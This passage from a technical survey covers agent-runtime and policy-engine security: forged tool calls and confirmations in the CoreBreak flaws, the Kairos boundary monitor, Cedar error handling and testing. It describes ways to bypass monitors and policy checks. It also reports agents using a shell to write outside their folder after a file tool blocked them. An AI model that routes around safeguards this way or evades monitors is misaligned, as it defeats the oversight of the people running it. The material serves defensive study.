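Durable repairs make the policy engine check the same object that the executor uses. A plan interpreter such as CaMeL's can easily do this for values in its own memory. It works out a call's arguments before the call reaches the policy engine, so it can pass the same objects to the policy function and then to the tool.

Those objects must not change between the check and the execution. In the earlier example, one list had two names, `files` and `attachments`. If an interpreter runs several steps in parallel, or waits for a person to approve an email, another step could add the budget to that list after the check, and the email would go out with an attachment that nobody had approved. The interpreter can prevent this by copying the arguments before the check and using only the copy from then on.

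A document on a server is harder to protect because the interpreter cannot stop other people from editing it. The plan can refer to the document by a permanent identifier instead of its name, so the tool at least uses the right document. If the contents matter, the call can also include the version number that the policy engine checked, and a server that supports such requests can refuse the call if the version has changed.

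Some tools take code as an argument, such as a shell command. Progent's rules compare the values of arguments, so if the tool passes the command to a shell, a rule about that command has the same weakness as the guards in the survey. The tool can avoid this by accepting a program's name and a list of arguments, then starting the program without a shell. Docker made this change for kits' installation commands in version 0.53.0. When a kit supplies the command as a list, that version passes each argument exactly as written. The policy still has to account for what the program does with its arguments, and failing to do so is one of the gaps in Continue's guard.

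This also affects which code a security claim depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places most tools outside the trusted computing base. But a policy that restricts who may receive an email holds only if the email tool interprets the address as the policy engine did. That part of the tool has to be correct, even if another company wrote it. Developers can reduce this dependence by giving the tool less to interpret. For the budget email, the tool could accept only an employee number and look up the address itself, so that text from the notes never reaches the code that parses addresses.

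## Tool calls that never pass the check

A policy engine can refuse only the calls it receives. If the software around it offers another route to a tool, calls that take that route go ahead regardless of the policy. Complete mediation is the requirement that every path to a tool runs through the check. Anderson set the same requirement when he said a system must always invoke its reference monitor. A test suite that sends calls only along the intended path cannot detect a violation, because the check works on that path.

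### Where calls enter an agent's event loop

An agent runtime is the program that runs the agent loop. Most runtimes can also save a conversation and continue it later. This simplified loop can continue a saved conversation, but it has a mediation bug:

```
messages = stored history + new request
repeat:
    if the last message already contains a tool call:
        call = that tool call
    else:
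        call = ask_model(messages)       # finish if it requests no tool
        stop if the policy engine refuses call
    if call needs approval: wait for an approval message
    result = run_tool(call)
    add call and result to messages
```

The first branch is needed when a runtime stops after the model has requested a tool but before the tool has run, for example because the program restarted. When the runtime continues, it should run the waiting call without asking the model again. But the policy check covers only calls that have just come from the model, so anyone who can put a tool call at the end of the stored history can run a tool unchecked. Moving the check to the line directly above `run_tool`, which both branches must pass, fixes this.

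Even then, calls can enter or change in other places:

| Entry point | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model output | This is the normal route, but an injected instruction may influence what the model requests |
| Stored history | A tool call that no model produced is waiting at the end |
| Resumed session | The runtime loads a saved record that somebody has altered |
| Approval message | The approval names a different tool, or different arguments, from the original request |
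| Sub-agent | A second loop runs tools with its parent's permissions |
| Direct interface | A relay, a debugging page or a shell reaches the tool or its target without entering the loop |

### The CoreBreak flaws

In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws they called CoreBreak in agent runtimes from Amazon, Google and Vercel at the Black Hat security conference. According to trackr.live's blog post *CoreBreak*, all of these runtimes could run a tool without confirming that a model had asked for it.

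Amazon's flaw was in the AgentCore harness, a ready-made agent runtime that AWS operates for its customers. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that if the last message of a request contained a tool call, the event loop could run the named tool directly, bypassing the model and its associated security controls. The caller had to be logged in and could run only the tools configured for that harness. By 31 July AWS had changed the service to reject such messages before they reach the loop, so customers had nothing to install.

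AWS's developer guide page *Security and access controls* says that anyone who passes the login has access to all the tools on the harness, so a logged-in caller may have been entitled to use them anyway. The flaw would matter more if a company's application logged in with its own account and forwarded messages from the public. A member of the public could then have chosen a tool and its arguments, unless the application filtered the messages. AWS also lets customers write policies for tools that they connect through a separate gateway. Those policies should still apply to a call that skipped the model, because the call would have to go through the gateway to reach the tool.

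Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, can pause a tool call until someone confirms it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an attacker who could insert events into the session history could forge the confirmation and run an unauthorised tool. ADK didn't verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Google rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, assuming the attacker needs no privileges. As trackr.live points out, that depends on how a developer has built the application around ADK. Google fixed the flaw in version 2.5.0 on 16 July.

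Two Vercel packages connect coding agents in a sandbox to tools on the host computer. A relay between them accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script, but whoever starts a program can usually choose its command line. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* says untrusted code in the sandbox could use the host's tools to look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services. The attack needed Linux, an active session with at least one host tool, and hostile code already in the sandbox, such as a malicious dependency. The CVE description names the wrong package, `harness-opencode`, while the product field in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64650*, a copy of the record, correctly names `harness-codex`. The other package has the same flaw, listed under a separate CVE number.

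| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Can injected text reach it? | CVSS score | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore harness, CVE-2026-18830 | A login, or an application that forwards messages unfiltered | Not by itself | 8.6 | On AWS's servers by 31 July |
| Google ADK, CVE-2026-18236 | A way to write events into the session history | Not by itself | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0 |
| Vercel `harness-codex`, CVE-2026-64650 | Code running in the sandbox | Only if it first makes the agent run hostile code | 6.3 | Version 1.0.29 |
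| Vercel `harness-opencode`, CVE-2026-64651 | Code running in the sandbox | Only if it first makes the agent run hostile code | 6.3 | Version 1.0.28 |

An instruction hidden in an email or a web page could not by itself trigger any of these flaws, because it enters the conversation as text inside a tool result, and the runtime does not treat that text as a tool call, an approval or a process. The Vercel flaws come closest to being triggered this way, because an injected instruction might lead a coding agent to install a malicious package, which could then contact the relay. Making the model more resistant to injection would not have fixed the runtime in any of these cases.

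The branch that continues a waiting call also exists in Strands Agents, the open-source library underneath the AgentCore harness. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* documents this behavior. The library treats the message history as trusted, and its Python version runs a tool call in the last message without calling the model. Under the library's rules, this is a design limit, and the bug is in any application that builds the history from untrusted input. The managed harness is different because AWS promises that its tools run only as a result of the model's reasoning.

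Customers who host their own agent code on AgentCore do not get the harness's protection, so they have to filter the input themselves. Strands Agents advises them to build the history only from sources they control. If that isn't possible, they should remove tool calls from the end of the history until the last message contains none, since deleting one message can leave another tool call at the end. Forged tool results can still remain in the history. They run nothing directly but can mislead the model about what a tool returned.

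Fixing one entry point does not protect the others. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79696* (2026) describes a flaw in ADK's web interface that let an attacker without a login run code by submitting a crafted replay of a test session. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. It affected versions 2.0.0 to 2.6.0, including the release that had fixed the forged confirmations, but only on installations with the testing library pytest. Google fixed it in version 2.7.0.

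### Three coding agents tested as operating systems

The CoreBreak flaws are mistakes in particular products. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, looked for more general gaps by comparing coding agents with operating systems, since both manage files, processes and network connections for other programs. They checked agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found that 65, mostly protections, had no counterpart. They then ran thirteen experiments on three command-line agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

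Each run took place in a new container without internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of a model, which showed whether the runtime would block an action regardless of the model's choices. In others, the same real model decided what to do for all three agents, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times.

One test checked whether an agent could write a file outside its working folder. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked these writes even in the agent's most permissive mode, including attempts that went through links. But a shell command could write to the same place. In all five runs with a real model, the model used the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The model was trying to complete its task, and no attacker was involved.

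The file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI did not block the write in that mode. This is less surprising, because a user who chooses that mode has asked for few restrictions. By default, Codex CLI uses a sandbox that the operating system's kernel enforces, and this sandbox also covers shell commands.

Network access had the same gap. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have web-fetching tools that check which server they are contacting, but a shell command reached an internal server in all three agents. With a real model, Codex CLI did this in five of five runs, Gemini CLI in one and Claude Code in none. Claude Code's model never tried, so its runs don't show whether the runtime would have stopped the command.

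In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the folder if and only if its parent could. Having a sub-agent read untrusted files therefore gives no protection unless the developer also takes away its tools. In Codex CLI, a sub-agent could also put a false sender's name in its report, and the parent model could not tell it from a real one. Li and colleagues did not measure whether this changed the parent's behaviour.

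The researchers added a forged record to a saved conversation and then resumed it. All three agents loaded the record as a message from the user in all eight runs each. The agents ignored records in the wrong format but did not check where a correctly formatted record had come from. They did not carry over the previous session's permission mode, so the forged message did not automatically inherit its permissions.

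Forging such a record requires write access to the user's files, so Li and colleagues do not consider it an exploit. However, they also found that Claude Code and Codex CLI can rewrite their own saved conversations in the most permissive mode. An injected instruction might therefore make an agent plant a "user" message for its next session. The researchers tested the two halves of this attack separately, with harmless text, but did not test the full attack. Such a message would be especially damaging in a design like CaMeL's, because the planner treats all user messages as trusted.

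The real-model results are only rough estimates of how often something happens, because five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. They also come from one model and particular versions of three products. The scripted results are more reliable because they depend on the runtime's code and not on a model's output.

### Binding a call to the event that authorised it

The repairs to the CoreBreak flaws suggest a general rule for the line that runs the tool. It should accept a call only if the runtime holds a matching authorisation:

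```
run call c only if some authorisation a satisfies:
    a records a tool call that the runtime itself received from the model
    a and c have the same session, tool and arguments
    a has not expired, and no earlier call has used it
```

Vercel's repair comes close to this. The relay now needs a short-lived, single-use authorisation that matches the tool name and input in a model event observed by the relay's own software. Matching the input prevents an attacker from changing the recipient of an approved email, and the single-use limit prevents them from sending it twice. AWS applies a similar rule when the customer's own program runs a tool and sends back the result. The harness stores the model's call and resumes it only if the result matches.

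The runtime must also keep the authorisation somewhere the attacker cannot write. In the case of Google's flaw, comparing a confirmation with the original call in the session history stops a forged confirmation, but an attacker who can insert events might forge the original call too. trackr.live describes a related flaw, fixed in the same release, in which ADK accepted tool calls inside events that came from the user. A runtime can keep its authorisations in separate storage, or sign them with a key that neither the agent nor its callers hold. In tests by Li and colleagues, Codex CLI did neither for approvals from a second model that reviewed actions, and stored that model's verdict in a file the agent could edit.

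Operators of existing systems can search their logs for tool runs with no recorded authorisation. trackr.live suggests flagging every tool run with no earlier model call in the same turn. Its sample query is weaker because it compares only the first tool run with the first model call, so a legitimate tool run at the start would hide a forged one later. Missing log entries can also cause false alarms or hide an attack.

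Even a perfect match proves only that the model requested the call. If an injected instruction has misled the model, the request still gets a valid authorisation, so the policy engine has to decide whether to allow it. Binding also has no effect on what a program does after it starts. For example, Gemini CLI's model did request the shell command that wrote outside the folder.

### Moving the check to the system boundary

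Kairos (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) deals with that last problem by checking effects instead of tool calls. The whole agent runs in a small virtual machine with three channels to the outside: files in the user's working directory, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives instructions. A monitor on the host controls these channels. The monitor receives the same kind of file operation whether the agent writes a file with its file tool, a shell command or its own script.

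The monitor refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that determine it, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers everything else, holding the effect back while the agent continues working. Deferred file changes go into a copy of the directory that only the agent can see, and a proxy holds outgoing requests and gives the agent a stand-in reply. The monitor cannot defer a request to fetch a page, because the agent needs the real reply, so it must either release or refuse the request.

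Suppose a setup guide contains an injected instruction to install a Git hook, a script that runs whenever the developer saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides install hooks, so the monitor defers the change. The agent continues, and when the hook runs, it tries to send the developer's secret key to an outside server. The policy refuses that request. A separate decision-maker, called the oracle, then reviews the hook and what it tried to do, and discards the hook. The oracle was a language model in the experiments, but it could also be a person. The oracle can release only what the policy has deferred, so it can never overturn a refusal.

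Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement from authorisation. Confinement means that no effect leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is completely hostile. This depends on the monitor and the isolation being correct, and on there being no channel that the monitor doesn't control, such as AgentCore's DNS leak. The connection to the company that runs the model is an exception, which Kairos allows on the assumption that the company doesn't cooperate with the attacker. Authorisation means that the monitor releases only the right effects, which the researchers don't guarantee and could only measure.

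On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

When Kairos refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, it completed only 42.7% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. The policy therefore provided most of the security, while deferral and the oracle made the system usable. In another benchmark, where an attacker rewrote each injection over several rounds to evade the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

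These figures do not measure whether confinement works. The benchmark tools are simulated and have no real boundary, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for the monitor.

Applied to the earlier cases, binding and the boundary monitor would cover different failures:

| Case | Binding calls to model output | Monitor at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A forged tool call in stored history | Refuses it, because the model never made it | Checks its effects like any others |
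| A shell write after the file tool refused | Allows it, because the model requested the command | Checks the write |
| A forged user message in a resumed session | Allows the calls that the model then makes | Checks their effects, but may not detect the forgery |
| Sandboxed code that uses the host's tools | Refuses it | Checks it only if the relay is one of the monitored channels |

### What the boundary monitor cannot see

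The monitor covers more actions but receives less information about each one. When the employee's assistant emails the budget, CaMeL's policy engine receives a call to the email tool, with one argument labelled as the recipient and another as the attachment. At the boundary, the monitor receives the same action as a web request to the company's mail service. It has the destination server and the contents of the request, but not which tool produced it or what each value is for. The monitor could search the contents for the recipient's address, but it might parse the request differently than the mail service does.

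Hempel and colleagues call this the semantic gap. A policy at the boundary can express only some of the rules that a policy about tools can. The monitor has to defer the other decisions to the oracle, which tries to infer what the user wanted by reading the original request and the record of the agent's actions. An attacker may have written part of that record, so the oracle is itself vulnerable to prompt injection.

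The monitor also cannot follow data inside the virtual machine. It compares the values in an outgoing effect with values that came in earlier, ignoring only differences in spacing and capitalisation. If the agent rewrites a trusted value, the monitor cannot match it and defers a legitimate action. If the agent encodes the budget before sending it, the monitor may fail to match the secret and let it leak. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume, for authorisation, that an injected agent does not deliberately disguise values. An interpreter with correct labels does not need this assumption because the encoded text would inherit the budget's label.

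The benchmark results probably understate the gap because the policy specified, for each simulated tool, whether its action was reversible and which argument held the destination. A monitor that receives only file operations and web requests does not have this information.

Hempel and colleagues consider tool-call checks and boundary checks complementary. But to close the gap, the boundary monitor would need the plan interpreter's labels, which would be trustworthy only if the interpreter ran outside the agent's virtual machine.

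## Wrong decisions inside the policy engine

A policy engine can approve a tool call that its policies were meant to forbid, even when the call is unambiguous and has correct labels. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, is a good example because its developers have published both its decision rule and a list of its defects.

An application sends Cedar a request with four parts: the principal (who wants to act), the action, the resource it affects, and a context record with any other facts. Each policy either permits or forbids certain requests, and it counts as satisfied if it applies to the request and its conditions hold. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, give this decision rule:

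```
Allow   if at least one permit policy is satisfied
        and no forbid policy is satisfied
Deny    otherwise
```

Cedar therefore refuses a request that no policy covers, and one satisfied forbid policy overrides any number of permits.

Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes how the library applies the rule to agents. A handler turns each tool call into a Cedar request, with the user as the principal, the tool's name as the action and the tool's arguments in the context. If no permit policy matches, the handler denies the call and tells the agent why.

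### A forbid policy that stops forbidding

Suppose a company lets its assistant send email, except to people who may not read the attachment:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
unless { context.recipient_cleared == true };
```

The program that builds the request compares the recipient with the attachment's permitted readers. If it finds the recipient there, it sets `recipient_cleared` to true. Otherwise, it leaves the key out. Reading a missing key raises an error, and Cedar ignores any policy that raises an error, so only the permit policy remains:

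| Recipient | `recipient_cleared` | Forbid policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four colleagues | True | Not satisfied | Allow |
| The outsider | False | Satisfied | Deny |
| The outsider | Missing | Error, so ignored | **Allow** |

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post on Cedar's pitfalls, works through the same mistake in a policy that should have restricted an administrators' server to one network. One repair is to test for the key before reading it:

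```
unless { context has recipient_cleared && context.recipient_cleared == true };
```

If the key is missing, the first half is false, so Cedar never evaluates the second half. The exception doesn't apply, the forbid policy is satisfied, and the decision for the outsider changes from Allow to Deny. The company could also make the program always set the key to true or false.

Ignoring a permit policy can only cause a wrong refusal, while ignoring a forbid policy can cause a wrong approval. According to Cedar's documentation, only the conditions after `when` or `unless` can raise an error. A forbid policy with no conditions therefore can't be ignored because of an error.

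Tests can easily miss such an error, because Cedar stops evaluating a condition once the outcome is certain. One Cloud Please gives the example of a login policy that allows access from the main site or by a special emergency account, but misspells the attribute for the emergency account. Logins from the main site work because Cedar never evaluates the second half of the condition, so the error appears only when someone tries to use the emergency account and is locked out. The same mistake in a forbid policy would let in someone the policy was meant to block.

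Cedar can allow a request when a forbid policy raises an error, but this is documented behaviour, not an implementation bug. Cedar's security guide lists it among the things developers must understand, and the core library of Cedar 4.11.0 includes a test that expects Allow when the only forbid policy raises an error. According to a comment in the code, the developers debated other ways of handling errors, but the library offers only this one.

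### How a schema prevents the error

Cedar's validator can find the faulty policy before anyone uses it. The developer first writes a schema that lists the types of principals and resources, the actions, and the attributes that each may have. The validator then checks every policy against each combination of principal and resource types that the schema allows for an action.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains how the language's validator handles attributes that may be missing. As the validator works through a condition, it keeps a set of the optional attributes known to be present, which starts empty. The test `context has recipient_cleared` adds that key to the set for the expression after `&&`, because Cedar evaluates that expression only if the test succeeds. The validator rejects any policy that reads an optional attribute outside the set, so it rejects the company's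 original policy and accepts the repaired one.

The validator guarantees that an accepted policy won't raise a type error, but only for requests that match the schema. If the schema declares `recipient_cleared` as required, the original policy passes validation, but a request without the key still causes the error, so the application also has to check its requests against the schema. Validation is also optional. The Strands Agents reference page for the handler, *strands.vended_interventions.cedar.cedar_authorization*, lists the schema as an optional argument, though the handler can generate one from the tools' definitions.

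A valid policy can also do nothing when information is missing. A design proposal for Cedar quotes a policy that forbids anyone but the owner from accessing private documents. The policy's `when` clause first tests whether the document has the attributes `owner` and `isPrivate`. If either is missing, the policy forbids nothing and produces no error. The validator accepts this policy as well as the company's repaired one, which has its presence test after `unless` and therefore leads to a refusal when a key is missing.

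### Ignoring the policy or refusing the request

Cedar's developers considered failing closed, that is, denying a request whenever any policy raises an error. They decided against it because adding one faulty policy to an application that works with 100 could make the application refuse every request. They also argue that ignoring errors is more flexible, because every answer includes diagnostics that list the policies with errors, and the application can use these to refuse the request itself.

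This reasoning is sensible for a large web application, but less so for an agent, because an email sent by mistake can't be recalled, whereas a wrong refusal delays a task. An attacker may also influence the values that policies check. If a policy compares a payment with a limit and the amount arrives as text instead of a number, the comparison raises an error. Anyone who can cause that error can switch off the forbid policy that contains the comparison.

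The 101st policy in the example also fails on every request, and the validator finds that kind of mistake in advance. An error that remains after validation probably comes from an unusual request, and failing closed would refuse only that request. Validation does make the choice of whether to fail closed less important, since fewer errors remain.

A compromise would be to treat a forbid policy with an error as satisfied and a permit policy with an error as not satisfied. An error could then never turn a refusal into an approval, and a broken permit policy would not affect other policies. But a broken forbid policy that covers every action would still stop the whole application.

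Other engines let operators choose how to handle errors. By default, Cerbos's authorisation engine silently skips errors in conditions, but version 0.55.0 added a strict mode that turns them into denials. The documentation page *Failure policy* describes another authorisation server that by default denies the request if anything fails, though an administrator can tell it to ignore failures.

An agent developer who uses Cedar can fail closed by refusing any call whose diagnostics list an error, as One Cloud Please also suggests, but has to confirm that the software around Cedar does this. Strands Agents describes its handler as fail-closed because it denies all tool calls if it can't identify the user, but an error in a policy is a separate case. The handler also has a setting for exceptions it throws. Cedar reports a policy error in an ordinary answer, so that setting helps only if the handler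 turns such reports into exceptions.

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, tries "forbid" rules before "allow" rules. If a checker with this design skipped a "forbid" rule whose condition raised an error, it would go on to the "allow" rules and might approve the call. The checker should instead treat the error as a match and block the call. Progent lets a policy specify a fallback action for blocked calls, and the same action could apply when a condition raises an error.

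### Values that the engine misreads

A correct decision rule still gives wrong answers if the engine misreads the values in a request. Cedar's developers found two such defects by comparing the production code with a simpler reference version on random inputs.

One defect concerned internet addresses. The production code accepted octal numbers, which use base 8, and the reference version did not. By an old convention, a leading zero marks a number as octal, but some software simply ignores the zero. The text `010.0.0.1` can therefore denote two addresses:

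| Reading of `010` | Value | Address |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal | 10 | 10.0.0.1, on a private network |
| Octal | 1 × 8 + 0 = 8 | 8.0.0.1, on the public internet |

Suppose a policy forbids an agent's web tool to contact private addresses beginning with 10. If the engine parses the first number as octal, it treats the address as public and allows the call. If the tool then parses that number as decimal, it contacts a server inside the company. An outsider who can put an address in the meeting notes can cause this.

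The safest repair is to reject any address with a leading zero before the request reaches Cedar, rather than choose one reading. If the address raises an error inside the forbid policy, Cedar ignores that policy and the call goes through. After the tests exposed a bug in the third-party package that parsed addresses, Cedar's developers eventually replaced it with their own code.

The second defect involved a string-length function that existed only in an early, unreleased version of Cedar. The production code and the reference version counted different units. A string can be measured in bytes, in code points (the numbered units of the Unicode standard) or in visible characters. If the accent in "José" is a separate code point, the name has four visible characters, five code points and, in the common UTF-8 encoding, six bytes. A policy that allows a maximum length of four would accept the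 name only if the function counts visible characters.

The gap can be much larger, because one visible character can contain many code points. A limit on a message's data size should therefore count bytes, and a limit on what fits on a screen should count visible characters. Cedar's developers removed the function after agreeing that it confused users more than it helped.

Aikido (2026) reports a similar bug in cedar-go, a Go version of Cedar, which applied time-zone offsets in the wrong direction. The resulting error is always twice the offset. For example, a payment made at 09:00 in a zone two hours ahead of universal time is made at 07:00 universal time, but the faulty code calculated 11:00. A policy that forbids payments before 08:00 universal time would therefore allow this payment when it should block it. An attacker can exploit the bug only by influencing a date and time that a policy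 reads. Version 1.4.1 fixed it.

### Missing policies and stored decisions

A company may have thousands of policies, so Cedar evaluates only those that could affect a request. Cutler and colleagues describe a method that files each policy under the principal and the resource it names, or under "Any" where it names none. For a request by principal P concerning resource R, Cedar collects the policies filed under every pair in this set:

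```
K = (ancestors(P) ∪ {P, Any}) × (ancestors(R) ∪ {R, Any})
```

The ancestors are the groups that contain P and the folders or other containers that hold R. Suppose the budget is in a folder called `finance` and a forbid policy covers the whole folder. The correct method finds this policy because `finance` is an ancestor of the budget. A faulty version that looked up only the file would miss the policy, and a general permit policy would then allow the call.

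The selection is sound if no policy it leaves out could have been satisfied. Cedar's developers have proved this for their algorithm, which made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average in their tests. But the proof assumes that the data about groups and folders, which the application supplies, is correct. If the application omits the fact that the budget is in `finance`, Cedar treats the budget as being outside it. No error occurs, so refusing calls with errors in their diagnostics would not help.

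An engine or the program around it can also save time by reusing stored decisions. This is safe only if each stored entry records everything that could change the decision, including the context, the group data, the policy version and, for an agent, the labels. Suppose the employee types an address and the engine approves an email to it. Later, another plan takes the same address from the edited notes. The two calls have identical arguments but different labels, so a cache that compares only arguments would wrongly reuse the first approval. Docker's stored approvals, which did not check where a credential was going, failed for much the same reason.

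### Errors in converting requests and policies

Cedar's engine is written in Rust, so applications in other languages need a package that converts their data for it. CedarJava, the package for Java, had three flaws that became public in 2026.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) describes the first as a policy injection vulnerability. According to Kodem's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026), a method that turned values into policy text failed to escape special characters such as quotation marks, so part of a value could become part of a policy. The fix is to escape those characters.

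Kodem's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) explains that the second flaw could make the engine treat a record as an entity, Cedar's term for a principal, action or resource. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026), an attacker must control the names of the record's fields, and a policy must read the record in a condition. A Java agent might meet the first requirement if it copies a tool's arguments into the context and one argument is a record with freely chosen field names. Versions 2.3.6, 3.4.1 and 4.9.0 fixed both flaws. For anyone who can't upgrade, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50975* recommends checking requests against a schema and rejecting reserved field names in user-controlled data.

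The third flaw was in a method that compares two identifiers. It returned false when a program compared an identifier with itself and true when the program compared one with nothing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55771* (2026) notes that Cedar's own decisions were unaffected, because the Rust engine computes them, but applications that used the method for their own checks could get wrong answers. All three flaws were in the code around the engine, so a correct engine would not have protected the application.

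Web requests also need to be converted. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes a flaw in Cedar's package for Express, a web application framework. Applications could not rely on the package alone to authorise requests if they defined actions with different permissions on overlapping web paths.

### Flaws in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose policy engine with its own language, Rego. It had a flaw similar to the policy injection in CedarJava. When OPA runs as a server, applications request decisions through a web path, which OPA turns into a Rego query. Styra's *CVE-2025-46569*, a post by the company whose team fixed the flaw, explains that OPA could mistake parts of a crafted path for Rego code. An attacker could make the query succeed or fail, which could produce a wrong decision. They could also slow the server down by making the query require too much computation.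 In some circumstances, they might also obtain secrets from the server's environment variables.

An attacker could exploit the bug only if the server was open to an untrusted network and the policy restricting access to it didn't check paths strictly enough, or if an application built the path from unchecked outside input. The second case matters most for agents, because a gateway might insert a tool's name or an argument into the path. Styra expected few installations to meet either set of conditions. OSV's *CVE-2025-46569* (2025) lists version 1.4.0 as the fix. Operators who can't upgrade can restrict access to the server and accept only a fixed list of paths.

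An older flaw affected operators who run policies written by other people. They could give OPA's compiler a list of unsafe built-in functions, and it was supposed to reject any policy that used one. Version 0.40.0 let policies substitute one function for another with the keyword `with`. OSV's *CVE-2022-36085* (2022) explains that the check for unsafe functions did not account for this feature. Version 0.43.1 fixed the flaw, and OSV recommends replacing the list with a newer feature that declares a policy's capabilities. Text in a tool result can't exploit the flaw alone, because the attacker has to supply a policy. Untrusted text could reach it if a model that reads the text also drafts the policies. Smolagents had a similar gap, because its checks covered some operations that run special methods but not others.

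A third flaw was in the plugin that connects OPA to Envoy, a program that routes web traffic. Tenable's *CVE-2026-26205* explains that when a path began with two slashes, the plugin treated the first part as a server name and dropped it, so the policy evaluated a different path from the one that the application served. NVD's *CVE-2026-26205* (2026) dates the record to 19 February 2026, and version 1.13.2-envoy-2 fixed the flaw. *open-policy-agent*, a list of the project's published flaws, contains one more, CVE-2022-23628, which could put items in a list in the wrong order, and that can change a policy's meaning.

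### Rules that change during a task

Policies can also change while an agent is working. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its constraints. Progent's solver is meant to prevent this by letting only narrower rules take effect automatically, but it doesn't prevent this if a preset rule approves every expansion.

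The solver's answer is also useful only if the solver and the checker interpret the rules the same way. Suppose the current rule allows email to exactly two addresses, Anna's and Ben's, and the model proposes a rule with a text pattern that contains only Anna's address. If the solver matches the pattern against the whole recipient, it classifies the new rule as a narrowing from two addresses to one, and the change takes effect without approval. But if the checker accepts the pattern anywhere in the recipient, the new rule expands access to any longer address that contains Anna's, including one an outsider could register.

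Both programs would be working as designed, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. The developer can prevent it by requiring every pattern to match the complete value and by generating the solver's formula and the checker's rule from the same definition.

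## Finding bugs with generated tests

The faulty `format` operation in the toy interpreter returns the right text with the wrong label, so reading the resulting email doesn't reveal the bug. To find this bug, a test needs an input that reaches the faulty code in a situation where the fault matters. It also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell right results from wrong ones. An oracle may be a list of expected answers, a rule that every correct result satisfies, or a second program that does the same job.

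### Why injection benchmarks miss engine bugs

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which count successful injections, are poor at finding bugs in an engine because of both their inputs and their oracle.

The inputs differ mainly in wording. Ji and colleagues tried several standard templates for injected instructions and found that the choice made little difference to defended agents. A plan interpreter processes every version the same way, as a string. The plans come from ordinary requests, so they rarely combine operations in the unusual ways that trigger bugs.

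The oracle checks whether the attacker achieved the goal. In the budget example, the attack succeeds only if the planner inserts the figures into the email, the reader model returns the outsider's address, and the interpreter loses the label. If the reader model doesn't follow the outsider's instruction, the benchmark records a successful defence even though the interpreter lost the label. Better models therefore make engine bugs harder to detect. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so even an engine that approved every call would have scored perfectly.

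A good benchmark score can hide a weakness, as it did for IsolateGPT. Attacks succeeded in only 0.12% of cases on average across three benchmarks, yet the system's planner could read text that an attacker had written. The large-scale evaluation had not exposed this weakness, which Ji and colleagues found by studying how the system passes information between its models. They argue that static benchmarks probably overestimate how robust current defences are.

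Engineers can avoid these problems by testing the engine without any models. A generator writes the plans, and a small program that returns random answers replaces the reader. Each test then takes a fraction of a second, and the program can return the outsider's address whenever a test requires it.

### How Cedar's developers test their engine

Fuzzing means running a program on many random inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they keep any input that runs a new part of the code and alter it to make further inputs. Property-based testing also uses generated inputs, but checks each result against a rule. Differential testing gives the same input to two implementations and treats any difference between their results as a bug in one of them.

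Disselkoen and colleagues used all of these methods on Cedar, which has a production version in Rust and a simpler model in Lean, designed mainly to be easy to read and to prove theorems about. The part that evaluates policies and makes decisions takes 897 lines in the model and 4,877 in Rust. The model takes a median of 6 microseconds per decision and the production code takes 10, so running both takes little time.

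A fuzzing tool generates random policies, data about users and resources, and requests for both versions. Every day, the developers run each test target for six hours on four virtual processors, which produces millions of inputs for most targets. They chose six hours arbitrarily, but by the end of a run the tests reach little or no new code.

By 2024, the tests had found 21 bugs:

| What the test checks | Method | Bugs |
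|---|---|---|
| The Rust and Lean versions make the same decision, for policies with conditions | Differential | 6 |
| The same, for several policies without conditions | Differential | 0 |
| The Rust and Lean validators agree on whether a policy is valid | Differential | 4 |
| Printing a policy as text and reading it back gives the same policy | Property | 6 |
| The same, with automatic formatting in between | Property | 2 |
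| A policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error | Property | 3 |
| The parser, which reads policy text, survives random bytes | Fuzzing for crashes | 0 |

The one target that checked only for crashes found no bugs. This fits how policy engines fail, since an engine that wrongly returns Allow usually doesn't crash.

Four of the six differences in decisions concerned internet addresses, including the octal numbers described earlier. In another of the four, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid short form of address. When the two versions disagree, a person therefore still has to decide which one is right. If both versions make the same mistake, the test passes.

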